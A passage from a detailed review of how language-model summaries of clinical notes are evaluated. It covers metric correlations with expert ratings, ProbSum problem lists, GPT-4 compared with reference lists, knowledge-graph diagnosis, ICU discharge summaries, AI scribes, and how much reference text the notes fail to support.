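| Summaries for a radiologist | Hallucinations | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Summaries for tumour boards | Overall rating | 0.07 to 0.27 | not tested |

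Variation in output quality seems to explain some of these differences. The six models in the radiology study ranged from a weak one with 3 billion parameters to a much better one with 70 billion, and their mean recall grades ranged from 2.3 to 3.9 out of 5. In the tumour-board dataset with the lowest correlation, 91% of the ratings were 4 or 5, so there was little difference for a metric to detect. This problem should get worse as models improve.

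The radiology study also had a more narrowly defined task. Clinicians followed a fixed brief to include only the information needed for the scan in their references, and the experts judged relevance to the same purpose. A summary that resembled the reference was therefore likely to be what the experts wanted. The ProbSum prompt and reference lists did not share a brief like this.

Even in that study, the metrics were poor at finding false statements. One summary gave a patient's temperature as 39.0 °C when the record had 36.6 °C. ROUGE-L counts this as one wrong token in a long text, but the error might lead a doctor to look for an infection. The experts graded hallucinations only as present or absent, which limits the possible correlation, but ROUGE-L's 0.19 is still well below its correlations for relevance and recall.

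### Ranking systems instead of single outputs

Automatic metrics look more useful when used to compare whole systems. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) collected answers from 28 systems to 100 patients' questions about a hospital stay, with excerpts from MIMIC notes as evidence. Three medical students graded each of the 2,800 answers. The researchers averaged or summed the grades and metric scores for each system, then compared the ranking based on the students' grades with the ranking based on the automatic metrics.

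On whether the answers addressed the question, BERTScore's ranking of the systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.56 with the human ranking, which means the two rankings put about 78% of pairs of systems in the same order. ROUGE-1's tau was 0.44. These figures cannot be compared directly with the 0.122 for the SapBERT score on single lists, partly because the task was different and partly because averages vary less than single scores. If a metric's errors are independent from case to case, averaging over 100 cases makes the typical error ten times smaller (√100 = 10).

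ProbSum's ranking may therefore be more trustworthy than the ROUGE-L score of any one list, at least where the gap between two teams is large. But averaging over many notes removes only random errors. It doesn't correct the score of a system that loses points on nearly every note because it always writes full names where the reference has abbreviations.

Soni and Demner-Fushman also found that the correlation between BERTScore and human grades depended on the reference text. It was positive when answers were compared with a clinician's answer, but negative when they were compared with the patient's question and the essential sentences from the note. An answer that repeated the note could closely resemble those sentences without answering the patient's question. Similarity to the note worked well for measuring whether an answer used the evidence, and SARI, another word-overlap metric, reached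 a tau of 0.55 to 0.66 on that measure.

Scoring summaries against a reference can also favour facts that the notes don't support. In *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) sorted the facts in 200 MIMIC-III discharge summaries, and in summaries by two language models, by whether a checking program found support for them in the earlier notes. For Llama-3.3-70B, ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.49 with agreement on the unsupported facts and only 0.10 with agreement on the supported ones. The checking program was itself a language model, and an unsupported fact may still be true. Even so, ROUGE-L was a poor measure of how well Llama had summarised the notes.

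In the tumour-board study, some oncologists wrote a reference and then rated the models' summaries of the same patient. Yim and colleagues found that these oncologists often gave high ratings to summaries that differed considerably from their own references. One oncologist's reference described lung cancer confirmed by a biopsy of the right upper lobe. Gemini's summary put the cancer in the left upper lobe, and the oncologist gave it 5 out of 5 for factual accuracy. The oncologist missed a serious error if Gemini had the wrong side, but if the reference was wrong, any metric that relied on it would have penalised Gemini for being right.

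## Larger models and a medical knowledge graph on the same notes

Scoring a model's list by its similarity to a reference list cannot show that the model's list is better, because an exact copy of the reference always gets the highest score. In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, Van Veen, Van Uden and colleagues (2023) had physicians directly compare GPT-4's lists for ProbSum notes with the reference lists. In a later study, researchers gave T5 and ChatGPT facts from UMLS to try to help them infer diagnoses that the notes do not name.

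### Eight models and two ways to adapt them

The eight models ranged from FLAN-T5, with 2.7 billion parameters, to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. They summarised radiology reports, patients' questions, progress notes and conversations between doctors and patients. For a progress note, the models had to list three to seven problems, each in a few words, in order of importance. The input was the note without its Plan, so GPT-4 also received the laboratory values.

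Van Veen and colleagues adapted the models in two ways, in-context learning and QLoRA. In-context learning puts worked examples in the prompt. For each test note, software turned the text into a vector and picked the training notes with the closest vectors as examples. The team doubled the number of examples until the prompts no longer fitted. GPT-4 accepted 32,768 tokens, and an average note with its list takes 1,036, so 16 examples of average length would fit but not 32. QLoRA is a memory-saving form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters fixed and trains small matrices added to them. The team could not apply it to the GPT models, and compared the two methods directly only on radiology reports and patients' questions.

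A single example improved the scores in almost all cases, and GPT-4 with as many examples as possible did best overall. Med-Alpaca, a version of the open model Alpaca with further training on medical questions, mostly scored below Alpaca. *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models* (2024) similarly reports that the general model Llama 3 beat the medical model PMC-Llama on every measure in a group of tasks that included problem summaries, though Llama 3 was also newer.

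On the progress notes, GPT-4's ROUGE-L was 27.2, below the 30.1 that the paper quotes for Cambridge's combination of T5 models. The choice of examples may have inflated even that score. The team drew its 250 test notes at random, so if the collection contains several notes from one hospital stay, the closest example to a test note could have been the previous day's note, with its problem list.

### Physicians compare GPT-4's lists with the reference lists

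Five hospitalists, doctors who specialise in general hospital care, read the same 100 progress notes. Each note came with GPT-4's list and the reference list, unlabelled and in random order. The hospitalists used a five-point scale to judge which list captured more of the important information, which had less false information and which had less unimportant information. They did the same for patients' questions, and five radiologists judged the radiology reports. The table gives the average preference on a scale from −10 to 10, where positive numbers favour GPT-4 and an asterisk marks p < 0.001.

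| Task | Completeness | Correctness | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 2.8* | 1.7* | 0.0 |
| Patients' questions | 1.6* | 0.6* | 0.6* |
| Progress notes | 2.6* | 0.4 | 0.6* |

In the study's best-known result, GPT-4's summaries were better than the experts' in 36% of cases, equivalent in 45% and worse in 19%. Those figures combine all three tasks and all three questions. For problem lists, the physicians found GPT-4 more complete and slightly more concise, but not significantly more correct. All five preferred its lists for completeness, but one thought the reference lists were more correct.

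Five opinions about the same note are not independent, so the p-values may be too small if the test treated them as independent. The completeness result would still hold after a correction. Allowing roughly for how much the readers agreed, the 2.6 for completeness is about five standard errors above zero, while the 0.4 for correctness is only about one. Length does not explain the difference, since GPT-4's lists averaged 29 tokens and the reference lists 27.

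A larger doubt is whether the reference lists are the work of attending physicians, as the paper says. Its 755 notes probably come from ProbSum's training data, where the two medical students left out many of the problems in the doctors' Plans. GPT-4 could then be judged more complete for naming a problem that the doctor had also named. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4's lists were more complete than ProbSum's reference lists, but it did not test GPT-4 against a physician who wrote a list from the same note.

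Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, also question whether the study's design supports its title. Their review of 30 studies found only two that tested a model on outside data and only one that analysed risks to patients.

### Fabricated content and possible harm

Van Veen and colleagues counted three kinds of fabricated content but did not report them separately for problem lists.

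| Kind of error | GPT-4 | Human summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading of ambiguous text | 6% | 9% |
| Fact changed so that it is wrong | 2% | 4% |
| Information the input does not support | 5% | 12% |

The last row is hard to interpret for ProbSum. In one case, the reference list included a urinary tract infection that GPT-4 had not listed. According to the study's preprint, *Clinical Text Summarization*, a physician commented that the human was "hallucinating". But the reference list came from the doctor's Plan, which the readers did not see, and the full record may have supported the diagnosis. GPT-4 also found low blood pressure and anaemia that the reference list lacked, and missed a history of hypertension.

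GPT-4 did worse for a woman with cirrhosis from hepatitis C who was moved to intensive care because her oxygen level was falling. It listed eosinophilia, an excess of one type of white blood cell, although her note records those cells at 0.0%. It also listed anaemia and thrombocytopenia, which the reference list omits but her haemoglobin of 9.4 and platelet count of 38 support. The physicians still preferred the reference list on all three questions, by 5 points for completeness and 7 for correctness. GPT-4 could turn laboratory values into diagnoses, which T5 had failed to do in 2022, but it could also get them wrong.

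For the harm analysis, physicians reviewed 44 pairs of problem lists and 27 pairs of radiology summaries that differed in completeness or correctness. They judged what might happen if a hospital used the worse summary in each pair instead of the better one. The figure for severity of possible harm was 22% for the human summaries and 16% for GPT-4's, and the figure for likelihood was 14% and 12%. These percentages are shares of all samples, so if there were 200, the gap in likelihood is about four cases. A dangerous problem missing from both lists does not count as harm. The results combine the two tasks, so they do not show whether the human or GPT-4 problem lists were safer.

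### How a path through the knowledge graph leads to a diagnosis

In the second study, *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) estimate that 49% of the medical concepts in the ProbSum reference lists do not appear in the Subjective and Assessment parts of the notes. Their system, DR.KNOWS, tries to infer these concepts by searching a knowledge graph, a network in which each node is a UMLS concept and each link is a relation such as "causative agent of". A physician kept 107 of the 270 kinds of relation in UMLS and discarded the rest as unhelpful for diagnosis.

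The search starts from the concepts that extraction programs find in the note, for instance fever, cough and sepsis. The system collects the direct neighbours of each one. SapBERT turns the names of every concept into a vector, and a graph neural network then mixes in the vectors of the neighbours. In its standard form, one round of mixing is:

new hᵢ = MLP((1 + ε) hᵢ + Σᵤ hᵤ)

Here hᵢ is the concept's vector, u runs over its neighbours, ε is a learned number that sets how much the concept's own vector counts, and MLP is a small neural network. Another weighting reduces the influence of words such as "recent", which rarely lead to a disease.

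A second component ranks the paths. The better of its two versions combines three vectors, one for the note's text (x), one for the concepts found in it (v) and one for the path (p):

α = Σ Wᵢⱼₖ xᵢ vⱼ pₖ

The sum covers every combination of one component from each vector, and training sets the weights W. Another small network turns α into the path's score. The system keeps the best few concepts and repeats the search from them, so fever, cough and sepsis can lead in two steps to "pneumonia and influenza". If no neighbour looks useful, the path stays at its current concept.

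During training, the system learns to pick concepts that are in the reference list. It also learns to give the note a vector closer to paths that end at a reference diagnosis than to other paths.

On its own, DR.KNOWS was more precise than a simple extractor but missed more of the reference concepts. The extractor found 57% of them with a precision of 14%. The best version of DR.KNOWS found 37% with a precision of 19%, which raised the F-score from 21.1 to 25.2. The test included only diagnoses within two steps of a concept in the note, so these figures leave out the hardest cases.

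### Higher scores with the graph

The team then added the paths to the input of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-Turbo) and three fine-tuned versions of T5. It wrote each path as names joined by arrows. The table shows each model's scores on the ProbSum test notes without and with the paths.

| Model | ROUGE-L | Concept recall | Concept precision | Concept F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 29.08 → 30.72 | 39.17 → 40.73 | 22.89 → 24.28 | 26.19 → 27.78 |
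| Flan-T5 | 27.02 → 30.00 | 38.28 → 38.96 | 22.32 → 24.74 | 25.32 → 27.38 |
| Clinical-T5 | 25.84 → 25.97 | 30.37 → 29.45 | 17.91 → 22.78 | 19.61 → 23.17 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 19.77 → 15.49 | 23.68 → 25.33 | 15.52 → 17.05 | 16.04 → 18.21 |
| ChatGPT, 5 examples | 21.23 → 25.43 | 22.45 → 27.76 | 19.67 → 24.56 | 20.96 → 26.02 |

With the graph, the concept F-score rose for every model. For ChatGPT without examples, it rose by about two points while ROUGE-L fell by more than four, so ranking by ROUGE-L would have rejected the version that matched more diagnoses. ChatGPT with five examples gained the most, with recall and precision both rising by about five points, suggesting fewer omissions and fewer extra problems. Adding examples without the graph raised precision by four points but lowered recall slightly, apparently because ChatGPT wrote less.

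Gao and colleagues note that T5's ROUGE-L of 30.72 with the graph would have placed third in the 2023 competition, where the third-placed team scored 27.44. T5's score without the graph would also have placed third. The table reports each model's best result across several prompts, which can favour the version tested with more prompts. Some of the confidence intervals must be wrong. For example, ChatGPT's ROUGE-L of 25.43 with five examples and paths lies outside its reported interval of 23.53 to 25.35.

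### Human graders found no drop in omissions

Two medical professionals graded the explanations ChatGPT gave for 92 notes, with and without the graph. They recorded an omission in 15 explanations with the graph and 9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16). The paper's results section describes these as omitted diagnoses, but its methods section defines an omission as a failure to support a conclusion or give evidence for a diagnosis. The methods definition fits the counts better, because Croxford and colleagues' graders found missing diagnoses in most of ChatGPT's lists. The grading therefore doesn't confirm or contradict the rise in concept recall.

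The graders strongly agreed that the reasoning was correct in 51 explanations with the graph and 46 without. The paper reports p < 0.001, which seems too small for a difference of five explanations unless the test used every point on the grading scale. The graders did not count invented or mislabelled problems in the lists, so the evidence for better diagnoses comes from the concept scores.

The graph also introduced errors. For a patient whose note said "no known drug allergies", the extractor missed the negation and DR.KNOWS followed "drug allergy" to an allergy to dimetindene, an antihistamine. A language model that relied on this path would list a problem the patient did not have. For the same patient, another path correctly led to cirrhosis, but ChatGPT left it out. In a different case, two paths led to irrelevant conditions, a scrotal hernia and a chronic excess of white cells.

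### Newer models in emergency intensive care

There appear to be no published ProbSum results for the newest models. *RealICU* also includes the task of listing acute problems, and five senior intensive-care physicians annotated its cases. *Critical Care–Specific vs General-Purpose Large Language Models in Emergency Intensive Care Unit* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct recent figures on diagnosis, from tests of four models on 184 patients at a hospital in Shenzhen.

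Three of the four models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, were general. The fourth, Qiyuan 3.0.1, is a version of Qwen3-32B that the medical equipment company Mindray trained further for critical care. The models received the records of the whole stay, with the stated diagnoses removed, and listed diagnoses in order of priority. Three senior physicians wrote the reference diagnoses. A model's first diagnosis counted as correct if it had the same detailed code in ICD-10, the international classification of diseases, or if reviewers judged that it meant the same thing. The table shows these two kinds of match separately, along with first diagnoses that had an entirely wrong cause or organ system.

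| Model | First diagnosis correct | Correct by code alone | Wrong cause or organ system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiyuan 3.0.1 | 118 (64%) | 47 (26%) | 42 (23%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 109 (59%) | 31 (17%) | 48 (26%) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 105 (57%) | 37 (20%) | 56 (30%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 95 (52%) | 40 (22%) | 43 (23%) |

Human reviewers had to recognise most of the correct answers. If answers were scored by code alone, GPT-5.1 would drop from second place to last. Zheng and colleagues report that the ranking stayed the same under strict matching, but this is inconsistent with the number of answers they credit to reviewers.

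Qiyuan and Qwen3 made almost the same number of entirely wrong diagnoses, but Qwen3 gave the right category of disease with the wrong subcategory in 36 cases, compared with 6 for Qiyuan. If Qiyuan's extra training caused this difference, it mainly helped the model name diseases more precisely.

More information did not make the models more accurate. GPT-5.1 was right for 65% of patients with only the first 24 hours of data and 59% with the full record, while DeepSeek fell from 68% to 57%. Both drops could be due to chance. The reference diagnosis could also change between the two stages, so the later task may have been harder.

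The study gives less information about omissions, because it graded only the first three diagnoses on each model's list, against one main and two secondary reference diagnoses. The median number of matches was two for every model, and at least one reference diagnosis had no match for at least three-quarters of the patients. An unmatched diagnosis could still have been fourth on the model's list.

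## Intensive-care specialists judge summaries and notes written by models

An intensive-care discharge summary has to list the patient's diagnoses and tell the next doctor what happened and in what order. During the stay, someone also has to write down each day's plan. Three small studies asked specialists to judge such texts when models wrote them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance in Generating Clinically Relevant Intensive Care Unit Discharge Summaries* (Mudumbai, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested BART. *A pilot feasibility study comparing large language models in extracting key information* (Urquhart, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 at an Irish hospital. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, 2026) tested two versions of Claude as scribes, which turn the conversation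 on a ward round into a note. All of these models are now out of date, but researchers still grade newer ones in the same ways.

| | BART study | Irish pilot | Scribe pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | Ten MIMIC-III patients | Six stays | Five simulated cases |
| Input | 20 physician notes per patient | 15,021 to 61,006 words of notes per stay | Transcript of a ward round |
| Output | Discharge summary | Discharge summary | Daily progress note |
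| Graders | Four intensivists | Five intensivists, blinded | Three physicians, not blinded |
| Main scale | Six ratings from 1 to 5 | Checklist of 7 to 22 events | About 100 facts per case, each marked right or wrong |

### Discharge summaries joined from 20 notes

BART accepts about 1,024 tokens, and 20 intensive-care notes are many times longer. Mudumbai and colleagues therefore had BART summarise each note separately and then combined the results into one discharge summary.

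This method can lose the order of events. If a patient has an operation on day one and a consultant who first sees the patient on day five recounts it, the operation may appear again in the joined text, after the events of day four. Words such as "yesterday" also lose their meaning once the date of the note is gone.

Resolved problems can reappear in the summary in a similar way. If doctors copied a cured pneumonia into later notes, several of the short summaries may mention it. BART never processes the notes together, so it cannot detect that the pneumonia is over. It can also miss a slow change, such as a haemoglobin level that falls a little every day, because the fall looks unimportant in any single note.

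| Measure | Median rating (middle half of ratings) | Agreement between graders |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 4 (3–5) | 0.62 |
| Fluency | 4 (3–5) | 0.68 |
| Consistency | 3 (3–4) | 0.65 |
| Relevance | 3 (2–4) | 0.45 |
| Utility | 3 (3–4) | 0.48 |
| Overall quality compared with human summaries | 2 (2–3) | not given |

The agreement figure is an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the summaries rather than between the graders. The intensivists agreed fairly well on how fluent a summary was and less well on how useful it was.

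According to the abstract, the summaries often omitted patient-specific information, but it doesn't mention events out of order or repeated problems. The good coherence ratings suggest that the text was not jumbled, but a coherent summary can still have events in the wrong order, and a grader would have to check it against the notes to find out.

*Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* directly counts such errors in summaries of calls about patients with heart attacks. Two of 31 summaries listed events in the wrong order, although each covered a single call. Several times, the model also reported that a drug had been given when the doctor had only considered it or had it ready.

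One remedy is to sort the record by date before giving it to the model. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with rules that kept only turning points, such as the start and end of a drug or the day a test result returned to normal. The input then includes the end date of a resolved problem if the record contains one.

### A checklist of events fixed in advance

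The Irish team worked with notes by nurses, doctors and pharmacists at Galway University Hospital. The models received laboratory and imaging results only if a note mentioned them. European data law required consent from each patient, which kept the sample small. The team used five of the 11 stays to develop a prompt and six for the test. The six test stays came from five patients, one of whom also had a stay in the development set.

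Before the grading began, three clinicians who had worked on the prompt listed the important events of each test stay. The lists ranged from 7 events, after the removal of part of a colon, to 22, for a long stay with abdominal sepsis, and had 100 events in all. The graders gave 1 point for an event that the summary reported properly, 0.5 for one it reported in part and 0 for an omission:

inclusion score = points / events on the list

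A summary that covered eight of 22 events fully and two in part would score 9/22, or 41%.

A checklist of events measures omission more directly than word overlap does because its denominator is the number of events. Omitting the 72-year-old man's ulcers lowered ROUGE-L far more than omitting his GI bleed, but on a checklist each omission would lower the score by one point. A person decides whether "haemorrhage" covers "bleed", and extra text does not lower the score.

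Fixing the list in advance also helps graders notice omissions that they might miss in a fluent summary. The team also didn't need a doctor's discharge summary as a reference. Such summaries can contain many facts that the notes do not support (81.2% of the facts in the sample that Dua and colleagues checked).

| | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events included | 41.5% | 19.2% | 16.5% |
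| Placement of events | 42.9% | 22.1% | 17.3% |
| Readability, 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Accuracy, 1 to 5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| Average rank, 1 is best | 1.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Even GPT-4 missed more than half of the checklist. The scores are probably higher than a typical summary would get, because the team ran each model three times on each stay and the clinicians who had developed the prompt picked the best of the three summaries for grading.

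The first two columns compare two ways of using GPT-4, since ChatGPT also ran on that model. For the column labelled GPT-4, the team used OpenAI's programming interface, with software that split the notes into parts, had the model process each part and recombined the results. ChatGPT received the notes in chunks in a chat. The version of GPT-4 behind the programming interface accepted only 8,000 tokens, and if ChatGPT had a similar limit, it may have lost the early chunks by the time it wrote its summary. The team had also developed the prompt on the system labelled GPT-4. Length explains little of the difference between the two columns, because the summaries averaged 513 words for GPT-4 and 454 for ChatGPT.

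The placement score mostly repeats the inclusion score, because an omitted event presumably earns nothing for placement either. A model that included 42% of the events and placed them all correctly would score about 42% for placement. GPT-4's two scores are nearly equal, which suggests that it placed most of what it included sensibly. The placement score covered prominence as well as sequence. As an example of a fault, Urquhart and colleagues describe a summary that mentioned routine electrolytes before a naloxone infusion for an opiate overdose.

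A checklist is limited because it counts every event equally and someone has to choose the events. The prompt asked for a concise summary, and Urquhart and colleagues note that a physician's summary might not include everything on the list either. They did not test this, so 41.5% does not measure how GPT-4 compares with a physician. Two graders read each summary, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.42 for the ranking of the models and −0.15 for succinctness, which is worse than chance. The paper reports no kappa for the checklist.

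A checklist also does not cover anything the model adds, so the graders recorded invented statements separately. They found four, all in GPT-4's summaries. In two, GPT-4 wrote that drugs to support blood pressure or keep the patient sedated were to be stopped after the patient left intensive care. Patients do not normally leave on such drugs, so GPT-4 may have moved something from early in the notes to the end of the stay, which can happen when software joins partial summaries. In another, it wrote that the patient was not to have a central line (a tube into a large vein), although the patient was about to leave with one in place. Urquhart and colleagues consider all four errors minor.

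They counted no hallucinations for ChatGPT, but the comments on it include "errors regarding organ failure and life support". These errors may be mislabelled problems rather than invented ones.

Specialists have to write a new checklist for every patient, which limits the size of a study. *OmitEHR* (2026) tries to replace the checklist with a model of what clinicians usually include. A language model matches each sentence in old notes with the hospital course that a clinician wrote, and a second model learns from these matches which sentences clinicians tend to include. The system then looks for important sentences that a new summary does not cover. In a blinded review, clinicians confirmed omissions that the system had found. But the system will also learn to ignore anything that doctors habitually leave out.

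### Error counts for AI scribes

The scribe pilot used recordings of simulated rounds in a real intensive-care unit, with cases derived from real ones. Software transcribed the recordings and people reviewed the transcripts, so the results give little information about speech-recognition errors. Verma and a colleague split each transcript into a list of separate facts, then added to the list any unsupported statement from either model's note. With a third physician, they marked each item as correct, partly correct, omitted or invented. Their initial agreement was a kappa of 0.58, and they resolved disagreements by discussion.

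| Average per note | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 69.1% | 80.3% |
| Omitted | 21.6% | 9.3% |
| Partly right | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Invented | 1.3% | 3.9% |
| Number of errors | 32.0 | 20.2 |
| Severity per error | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Documentation quality | 35.8 | 38.3 |
| Length in words | 535 | 1,094 |

The order of the quality scores in the abstract makes 35.8 look like Claude 3.7's score, but the results section gives it as 38.3. The confidence interval for Claude 3.5's accuracy, 69.3% to 77.9%, is also wrong because it excludes the mean of 69.1%. The standard error implies a lower limit of about 60.3%, so "69.3" is probably a typo.

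Claude 3.7 omitted less than half as much as Claude 3.5, and omissions were the only type of error with a statistically significant difference between the two models. Claude 3.7 invented four statements per note, compared with about one for Claude 3.5. Its notes were longer, but it also invented about 50% more statements per 1,000 words.

The prompt may have contributed to unsupported statements in the notes. To reduce omissions, it included a template with a section for most organ systems, and the models sometimes filled in sections that the team had not discussed on the round. For example, Claude 3.7 wrote that a patient's anaemia was "likely related to critical illness" and that no transfusion was needed, but nobody in the transcript had discussed the cause or a transfusion.

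Most of the errors were in the Plan. Claude 3.5, for example, left out a blood test that the team wanted repeated at 2 pm. It also left a streptococcal bloodstream infection off one patient's problem list.

The quality score comes from the PDQI-9, a form on which graders rate each of nine qualities of a note from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 45 (the PDSQI-9 is a later form for model-written summaries). Only the two physicians who had developed the prompt filled in the PDQI-9, and they knew which model had written each note.

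### Rating how much harm an error could do

Counting errors gives the missed blood test the same weight as the missed infection, so the three physicians also rated each error's potential harm on a scale adapted from a US government agency. A score of 0 meant no harm, other scores below 2 meant low harm, and scores of 2 or more meant moderate to fatal harm. Claude 3.5 made one error rated 2 or more across its five notes, and Claude 3.7 made none.

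The average severity per error is less informative because it can fall when a note gets worse. A note with one dangerous error rated 4 has an average of 4, but adding nine harmless errors rated 0 lowers the average to 0.4. The scribe pilot's averages of 0.61 and 0.53 also don't show that Claude 3.7 made over a third fewer errors.

Kornblith (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reports that GPT-4 left relevant information out of 47% of its summaries of 100 emergency visits and hallucinated in 42%. The errors had an average harm score of only 0.57 out of 7, but three scored 4 or more, meaning they could cause permanent harm.

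Ratings also depend on the patients. TechTarget describes a study in which physicians found omissions in 25% of summaries but saw no potential for harm in 88%. The missing content was often a discharge plan for a stable chronic condition. Intensive-care patients have fewer stable conditions, so the same rate of omission could do them more harm. In all of these studies, graders estimated harm by judging what a reader would do with the text, because nobody used it to treat a patient.

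### What six or ten patients can show

The difference in quality scores between the two Claude models had P = .06, just above the usual limit of .05. This is weaker evidence against a difference than it looks, because the study had only five cases. Verma used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the two models case by case. The wins in five cases can fall in 2⁵, or 32, ways, all equally likely if the models are equally good. The most extreme result, in which one model wins all five, has a two-sided probability of 2/32, or .0625, and an exact test on five cases can't give a smaller P value. Claude 3.7 therefore almost certainly scored higher on every case, but the study was too small for even that result to be significant. The graders were not blinded, which is a better reason to doubt the difference than the P value.

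Small samples can reveal large differences and common failures. All three studies found omissions, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but they give only rough estimates of how often omissions occur. If the standard deviation of 15.2 points for GPT-4's checklist score describes the six Irish stays, a 95% confidence interval for its mean score runs from about 26% to 57%. The difference of less than three points between ChatGPT and Llama 2 is very weak evidence that one is better than the other.

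The biggest gap in this evidence is that small samples can miss rare errors. Claude 3.7 made no error in the top harm group in five notes, but a model that made such errors in 45% of its notes would still have a 5% chance of making none in five. The error rate that would leave the same 5% chance is 26% for ten notes and 3% for 100. Adding graders does not help much, because it does not add cases. Fifteen surgeons produced 150 sets of ratings of the cardiac-surgery summaries, but they all read the same ten cases.

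More graders help average out differences of opinion, which can be large. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine* (Klug, Burger and colleagues, 2026), eight Swiss specialists chose between pairs of model answers to clinical questions, and the kappa for their agreement was only 0.30.

Larger studies have found problems that a pilot could easily miss. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, blinded clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries from several departments. The model's summaries were less complete than the physicians' and about equally correct, and the total scores did not differ. But the reviewers rejected nine of the model's summaries (3.1%) as untrustworthy. At that rate, a study of ten patients would have a 73% chance of including no such summary. *Quality Evaluation of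 Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* found that, for 256 emergency department patients with acute poisoning, the proportion of high-harm records was significantly higher among those written by models than among those written by physicians.

*Edge-Hosted LLM-Assisted NICU Discharge Summary Generation* (Singh, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) is the largest intensive-care study, covering 401 newborns at a hospital in India. It extended the checklist to 72 fields, such as the length of an antibiotic course, and applied it to both the doctors' summaries and the model's. The model, GPT-4o mini, omitted fewer items than the doctors did (1,010 versus 2,703) and made fewer unsupported statements (31 versus 54).

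However, vital signs account for just over half of the difference in total errors, and doctors may have left out many blood-pressure readings on purpose. The team had also revised the model's prompt 15 times in response to omissions, while the doctors wrote their summaries as part of their routine work. The paper also reports conflicting scores for avoiding invented content. Its abstract gives 0.95 for the model and 0.78 for the doctors, but its discussion gives 0.692 for the model and 0.738 for the doctors. Clinicians designed the checklist, but GPT-4o mini used it to grade the summaries, including its own.

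## Hospital-course summaries and references the notes do not support

The hospital course is the part of a discharge summary that describes the patient's stay. Doctors have to write one anyway, so researchers can collect thousands of pairs of notes and hospital courses without paying annotators. Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues (2021) assembled 109,726 such pairs from Columbia University's medical centre in New York for *What's in a Summary?*. The notes for a stay averaged about 11,800 tokens and the hospital course 262. But the doctor who wrote the hospital course often knew things that are not in any of the notes the model receives.

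### What the doctor knew and the model did not

Part of the gap comes from the choice of notes. Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues kept admission, progress and consultation notes and left out nursing notes, radiology reports and all structured data. MIMIC-III does include radiology reports, but Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) point out in *VeriFact* that it has no notes from ordinary wards or outpatient clinics. If a patient spends two days in intensive care and six on a ward, the notes cover only two of the eight days in the hospital course. The doctor may also have included information from conversations with the patient and colleagues.

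Other facts are new at discharge, such as which drugs to stop and when the patient should see a cardiologist. These decisions might not appear in any earlier note.

Doctors also leave things out of discharge summaries. Adams, Alsentzer and colleagues call hospital courses "silver-standard" references because of such omissions, citing a finding by Kripalani and colleagues that 33% to 63% of discharge summaries lacked diagnostic test results and 7% to 22% lacked the treatment or hospital course. Medical students annotating the ProbSum notes could use the "Neither" label to remove problems that the rest of a note did not mention, but doing this by hand for 100,000 hospital courses would be impractical.

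### How much of a reference lacks support

Adams, Shing and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization*, measured how often the notes in MIMIC-III support the sentences of hospital-course summaries. For each summary sentence, software selected up to five of the best-matching sentences from the notes. A summary sentence counted as supported if the notes contained every diagnosis, drug, procedure, treatment and test it named, and if its BERTScore precision against the matching sentences was at least 0.75. Of about a million sentences, 41% met both criteria. Adams (2024), in a doctoral thesis that includes this work, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, reports that an average hospital course named 50 medical entities, 30 of which appeared in the notes.

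Some failed sentences were close to the notes. One hospital-course summary reported that a chest tube was removed "without complications", but the notes recorded only that the tube was gone. Another 9% of all sentences failed only on BERTScore, and some of those may be accurate paraphrases.

Dua and colleagues found that the notes supported a much smaller share of facts, 18.8% of 33,522. Much of the difference probably comes from the method. They used the whole discharge summary instead of the hospital course alone, and they counted a fact as unsupported if a single detail was missing. A note that mentioned a drug, for example, did not support a statement of its dose. They also left out laboratory tables and medication orders, so a haemoglobin value that the doctor took from the laboratory system counted as unsupported unless a note repeated it.

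Missing notes do not explain the low figure. The models could take only about 5,650 tokens of notes, so the team cut off the latest ones for 86 of the 200 stays. But support was even lower, at 14.3%, in the 114 stays whose notes all fitted, perhaps because shorter records contain less information. The checking program's mistakes are also unlikely to explain the figure. Five clinicians reviewed 20 of its decisions about support and agreed with 19, and a second language model's decisions matched 88% of a larger sample of 797.

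### How such references teach a model to invent

Fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in the reference, whether or not the notes support it. In one MIMIC-III pair, the hospital course records that a woman with lung disease was coughing and received Robitussin, a cough medicine, with and without codeine. The matching sentences from her notes mention the cough but not Robitussin. The model can make "Robitussin" more likely here only by learning that coughing patients tend to get it. It may then write that other coughing patients received Robitussin, even if their notes don't mention it.

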